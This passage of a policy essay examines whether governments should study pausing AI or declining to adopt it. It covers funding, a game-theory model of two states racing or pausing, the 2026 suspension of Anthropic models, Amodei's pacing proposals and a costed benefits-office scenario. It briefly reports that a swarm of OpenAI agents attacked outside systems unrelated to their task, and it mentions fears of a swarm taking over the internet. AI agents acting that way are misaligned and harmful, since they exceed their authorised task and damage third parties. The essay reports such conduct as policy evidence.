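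A government should not adopt MIRI's list as is, because Barnett and Scher had already concluded that a halt is the best course. They list the drawbacks of a halt, including delayed benefits from AI, and rate the danger of locking in a bad political order as moderate. But an official study would have to weigh these drawbacks properly, for instance by having health economists estimate what a ten-year delay in AI-designed medicines would cost.

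### Who pays for it

Most of the identifiable money for such work comes from private donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits for AI, committees with a veto, and off-switches among the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI in general.

The *Request for Proposals* from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, covers AI policy, technical governance and international coordination, with grants that typically range from $200,000 to $2 million a year. Research on halting would fit under several of its headings, but so would much other research. Even the largest typical grant is less than a fortieth of the British institute's yearly budget.

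Some projects are very small. In *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, one researcher seeks funding on the crowdfunding site Manifund to develop a way to prove how much computing power a developer used to train a model without revealing anything else about it. Such a proof could help verify a treaty. An AI-written review on the site raises doubts about whether the method can ever be cheap enough for frontier models.

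Britain is a partial exception to this reliance on donors. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research, commissioned Aarne and Petrie's report. In October 2026 the government also promised support for AI verification, with details to follow. The Cabinet Office describes verification as checking claims about how companies have developed and tested AI systems, so the money might go to auditing products rather than studying treaties.

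Verification also attracts funding as an aid to adoption. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that hardware checks could make it safe to give more people access to powerful AI. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million to help AI agents deal with each other securely, but staff told applicants in *Scaling Trust FAQs webinar 1* that it is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety would be at a disadvantage.

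This partly supports the critics' case and partly weakens it. A government that wants AI everywhere may still fund devices that could one day verify a pause. But that goal gives it no reason to fund work on pause triggers, treaties and restart conditions, which wouldn't help sell AI to hospitals. Governments seem to leave those subjects to donors.

### What the research follows

If strategies determined what institutes study, changes in research should follow changes in strategy. Britain fits this only in part. Ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and in February they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on national security, as techUK (2025) reported. Ministers had said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but the agenda that followed in May kept loss of control as a priority. The more promotional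 strategy and the new name therefore displaced social harms but not catastrophic risks.

In the United States the order was reversed. CAISI got its new name and narrower remit in June 2025, a month before the AI Action Plan appeared, so the plan cannot have caused the change. The administration's opposition to regulation, announced in January, probably shaped both. The centre's first major evaluation after the change rated Chinese DeepSeek models below American ones, a result that suits a government that describes AI development as a race. South Korea's institute opened a month before parliament passed the AI law, so the law did not set its original remit either.

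National security departments appear to have more influence than national AI strategies on which risks get studied. The British institute chooses risks partly by their threat to national security, and in mid-2026 its interim director was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security investments totalling £415 million. About 71% of this, £295 million, goes to biosecurity and cyber defence. The remaining £120 million goes to the institute and is nearly twice its earlier annual budget. None of the four investments is for research on halting. The Treasury says the package will "help drive adoption", so the security spending is also meant to promote AI.

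Security officials alone would probably not have chosen to study loss of control, because it involves no hostile actor. The idea more likely came from scientists. The institute recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where people had discussed the risk for years. Its research director, Chris Summerfield, is the lead author of *Lessons from a Chimp*, which criticised the evidence for AI scheming. The institute studies the risk despite such doubt among its leaders.

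Incidents seem to affect the timing and amount of funding. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the October funding to the resulting alarm. The planning for rogue agents began in the same period. But the institute had been testing for loss of control since at least 2025, so the incidents led to the expansion of an existing programme.

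By the end of November 2026, the institute was influencing politicians more than their strategies were influencing it. Its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* warned, with much uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham then called for a 2027 agreement among the G20 countries whose principles would include independent verification of AI development, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His officials will have to work out what such an agreement would verify and what should happen when a country breaks it. Those questions are on MIRI's list but not among the institute's six risk areas.

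## Whether pausing or declining to adopt AI is a real option

If nobody could pause AI or do without it, governments would lose little by leaving both options out of their strategies. Whether a country can pause depends mostly on its rivals, because it may fall behind them if it stops building frontier models. A benefits office can turn down an AI tool without rival countries agreeing to anything, so the main uncertainty is what the office would gain or lose by doing so.

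### A game with two states

Critics of a pause often argue that each state would rather race, whatever the other does, even if both would be better off stopping. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

In the model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and one (the Frontrunner) may have a lead over the other (the Laggard). Each chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would be a catastrophe for both. A state that wins after pausing is certain to keep control.

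The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W for losing to a rival that keeps control, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- −C for a catastrophe, whoever caused it

C can be greater than 1, because extinction could cost a state more than victory would bring.

If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty of the contest. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is the chance of catastrophe divided by σ. With a 15% chance of catastrophe and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the racing state's odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. Between evenly matched states, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

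Each state has two thresholds for C. In both formulas, r is the chance of catastrophe and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice.

- The state pauses if its rival also pauses when C is above W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / r − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C is above (1 − r) × W × q × (e^B − 1) / r − 1.

Depending on where C lies in relation to these thresholds, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

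| World | What the states do | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Defeat looks nearly as bad as catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | Catastrophe looks worse than defeat, and the states are close |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | The Frontrunner has a clear lead |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks far worse than defeat |

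### One case in numbers

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1, and both consider a catastrophe four times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Each such win is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25, so racing has an expected payoff of about 0.20. The same method gives the other payoffs:

| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
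|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Race | 0.20 | −0.18 |

In the Trust world, each government does better by doing what its rival does, whether that is pausing or racing, so the result depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will. If each government is convinced that the other will never stop, both race, and their forecast comes true even though both would have done better by pausing. This is the performative effect that critics of inevitability language describe, but here it can occur without rhetoric or vested interests.

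Whatever they expect, level states both race below the lower threshold of 1.59 and both pause above the upper threshold of 8.86.

The problem changes when one side has a lead. Suppose the Frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The Frontrunner now does better by pausing even if the Laggard races. But the Laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused rival, so it accepts the risk and races. Better diplomacy would not help, because the Laggard already trusts the Frontrunner to pause and is exploiting that. Sharing the gains might help, because the Laggard would also pause if a safe loser kept half the value of a victory.

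### What the result depends on

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in one large survey between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that severe. Others would choose a figure much lower or higher than 15%, so it is worth trying other values.

In the model, raising the chance of catastrophe to 30% makes states more willing to pause together (the first threshold falls to 0.58) but much less willing to pause alone (the second rises to 21.3). Pausing alone becomes less attractive despite the greater danger because the same number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. A state that accepts a 30% risk multiplies its odds of winning by 20, compared with 4.5 at 15%.

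The table shows both thresholds for level states, first with the original formulas and then with the gain in speed fixed at its 15% level.

| Chance of catastrophe | Thresholds in the original model | Thresholds with the speed gain fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 and 5.16 | 6.77 and 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.59 and 8.86 | 1.59 and 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 and 21.3 | 0.29 and 3.06 |

With C at 4, the original model puts evenly matched states in the Trust world at all three levels of risk (5%, 15% and 30%). With the speed gain fixed, they race at 5%, their choice depends on trust at 15%, and at 30% they pause whatever they expect of each other. So whether a pause is in a state's interest depends heavily on how much faster it could go by cutting corners, which no survey of researchers has measured.

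The thresholds also depend on σ, the uncertainty of the contest. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds at 15% risk to 0.76 and 2.16, because speeding up helps less when the winner is hard to predict. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures doubt about who will win, although they describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

The model's most serious weakness is its assumption that if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so with no risk. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. A pause that removed only half the danger would be worth less, and a permanent ban would give neither state the prize that makes pausing attractive in the model.

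Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Real states can change course from year to year, continue development with more safety work, misjudge each other's progress, and disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Leaders also face elections. More than two countries may eventually compete, and Roussel and colleagues expect this would leave less room for a pause. They treat self-interest as necessary but not sufficient for a moratorium, since states might still be unable to verify compliance.

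Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is thin. It consists mostly of open letters, opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes, and one of their examples is Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had already revoked when they wrote. The polls also measure how many voters are worried, not how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat, which is what C represents. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

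The model shows that self-interested states don't always have to race, but it can't establish that the United States and China are in a position where they would pause. The events of 2026 are more informative on that question.

### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to block access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own staff. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

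Officials feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

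Anthropic complained that the same standard, applied to every developer, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This implies that a strict enough government could stop American companies from releasing new models, perhaps without passing a new law.

The restrictions ended in stages. In late June officials let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, and OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

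So a government can suspend a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the company will obey. But the order only halted access, so Anthropic could keep developing its next model, even if that became harder for its foreign staff. The suspension also lasted less than three weeks, concerned hacking more than loss of control, and had no effect on Chinese developers.

### The September call to slow down

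In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted the option to slow down, and thought nobody yet had the technical and governance tools to do it.

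On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown in AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that, during the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

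Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

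He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was not proposing a pause in the usual sense. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's rivals agreed with his essay surprisingly quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk endorsed it within an hour, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis followed the same day. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement.

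In January, Amodei called humanity's passage into an age of superhuman AI "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He evidently sees no conflict between believing that AI will arrive and trying to choose when. A government could take the same position, so even a strategy that treats powerful AI as certain has no good reason to ignore how fast it arrives.

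According to Amodei, the size of democracies' lead over China limits how far they can slow down on their own. If American companies were nine months ahead and both sides would otherwise progress at the same rate, a complete American halt would use up the lead in nine months, and working at half speed would use it up in 18. On these assumptions, without China's cooperation, the United States could gain only some of the time Amodei wants.

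The executives gave up little by offering their support. Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. AI shares fell after the announcements, giving the companies another reason to hesitate. Martin also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. He thinks this explains why the companies prefer pacing to an indefinite pause. In this case at least, an inevitability assumption seems to have narrowed the options the executives were willing to propose, though people running trillion-dollar companies had other reasons not to propose stopping.

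In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also objects to leaving the decision to Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

### The White House response

President Trump refused within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China, where he said it already was. He called the warnings a hoax. He argued that America shouldn't slow down, not that it couldn't, so his refusal is evidence of a political obstacle but little evidence about whether a slowdown would work if a president wanted one.

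David Sacks, an investor who has shaped much of the administration's AI policy, challenged the companies to act alone. Garekar reports that he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He said they could hold back their unreleased models if the models were so frightening, and that the threat of lawsuits already gave them a selfish reason to do so. He suspected they really wanted rules that would handicap newer competitors.

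Sacks is right that no law forces a company to release a model, but restraint by one company may achieve little. If the two-state model is applied to two evenly matched companies, the chance of catastrophe is 15% when both race. When one pauses alone, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12%, while that company's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. A company could reasonably refuse to pause alone and still want a rule that binds everyone.

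His suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, and Karpf, who wants more regulation, partly shares it. It is also a reason for governments to study a slowdown themselves. Without their own analysis, officials must either trust companies that would profit from the rules or ignore what those companies say.

On 29 September, Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The one-page text calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it creates no legally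 binding rules.

Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only a start. The accord doesn't slow AI development, but the president, who had rejected a slowdown, endorsed the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan. They would let people check whether companies were keeping to a slowdown.

### Talks with China and a proposed speed limit

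The argument that China would never cooperate weakened somewhat in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are almost identical, but the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, which he soon made the official federal term. A future treaty on superintelligence would therefore need to define the term carefully.

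Both statements include a promise of another exchange by the end of November, but neither limits what anyone may build. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

These talks would be most useful in the Trust world, where each side needs some reason to expect restraint from the other. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives neither side much evidence that the other is holding back. That would require inspections or some other form of verification. There was also little sign that Chinese companies wanted to slow down. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt.

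In his November essay, Amodei calls for US legislation that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good choices can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a slower race could have the same outcome. Anthropic calls a pause infeasible but says it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so even Anthropic has a use for research on how to carry out a pause.

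Governments have now suspended models for a few weeks, and the leading American companies have accepted the idea of going slower. Nobody has tried a multi-year halt to frontier training across several countries, which is what the strongest advocates of a pause want. The events of 2026 can't show whether that would work, but they make it hard to argue that slowing down is too unthinkable to study.

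### Doing without AI in one service at a time

Declining to adopt AI is much easier to defend as a real option than pausing, because governments already do it. They ban some uses of AI, abandon some pilots and decline to buy some products. But they seldom compare in advance how a service would work with and without AI.

Strategies usually mention non-adoption only as a source of harm. The Pentagon, for example, warned of losses from failing to adopt AI but did not compare them with what the country might lose by adopting it badly. The warning is most convincing about weapons, since an army's needs depend on what its enemies have. It is less convincing about living standards, which depend on whether AI is better than the alternatives in each of thousands of jobs.

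The Pentagon has itself turned down AI when other considerations mattered more. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped contractors from using the company's AI in their work for the US military. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. The department could still buy AI from other suppliers, but it gave up access to some of the most capable models, which it could hardly have done if military necessity always required the best AI.

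A set of Canadian security scenarios is more balanced, because it lists both too little and too much adoption as dangers. An official who accepts both has to look for the point where more AI starts to do harm, which will differ between services. But to weigh the two dangers in a particular case, the official also needs a worked-out alternative to adoption.

### A scenario for a benefits office

A hypothetical office decides 100,000 applications for disability benefit a year. A company offers it an AI tool that reads medical evidence and drafts decisions for caseworkers to check. The figures in this example are invented, but a real office could estimate each of them.

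The scenario should start from the best service the office could realistically run without the tool. Comparing the tool with today's service is easier, but it credits the tool with improvements the office could make anyway. Suppose each application now takes a caseworker four hours, and the tool would save an hour and a half. A shorter application form would save half an hour by itself and remove some of the reading the tool would have done, so the tool would then save only one more hour.

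The tool costs £3 million a year. In a pilot, it also adds one wrong refusal per hundred applications. That is 1,000 extra wrong refusals a year, each costing £1,500 in appeals and hardship.

| Yearly effect of adding the tool | To today's service | To a service with the shorter form |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | £6 million | £4 million |
| Cost of the tool | −£3 million | −£3 million |
| Extra wrong refusals | −£1.5 million | −£1.5 million |
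| Net result | £1.5 million gain | £0.5 million loss |

The tool looks worthwhile only if the office doesn't compare it with a better form. The result could easily be the opposite. If the tool prevented 1,000 wrong refusals instead of causing them, it would bring a gain of £2.5 million even with the shorter form. A fair non-adoption scenario must allow for a recommendation to adopt.

Declining has drawbacks besides lost savings. Applicants may wait longer for money they need, and the office may find it harder to recruit caseworkers who have grown used to AI elsewhere. It would also learn less about a technology it might want later. But a caseworker who has read the whole file can explain a refusal to the applicant. The office would also keep medical records away from an outside supplier and avoid depending on that supplier's prices. Some of these effects are hard to express in pounds, so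 the scenario should list them separately, along with the people they affect. A small saving for taxpayers might not justify a long wait for people who are ill.

How easily a decision can be reversed deserves as much attention as the yearly balance. An office that declines the tool this year can usually buy it next year, perhaps at a lower price, whereas one that adopts it may lose experienced staff, sign a long contract and rebuild its records around one supplier's software. The scenario should estimate how long returning to the old way of working would take and what it would cost.

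The June suspension illustrates the danger. The office could have adopted the tool without changing the form, and cut its staff to match the savings. If the model its supplier relied on had then been unavailable for 19 days, the remaining caseworkers could have decided only about 1,200 of the 1,900 applications that arrive each week, and nearly 2,000 people would have been waiting when the model returned.

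An office unsure about the tool could have caseworkers decide a random tenth of applications without it. This would preserve their skills and show whether the tool still did better than they did as the tool and the applications changed. The office should also decide beforehand what would change its mind, such as a certain rate of successful appeals, and set a date to review the results.
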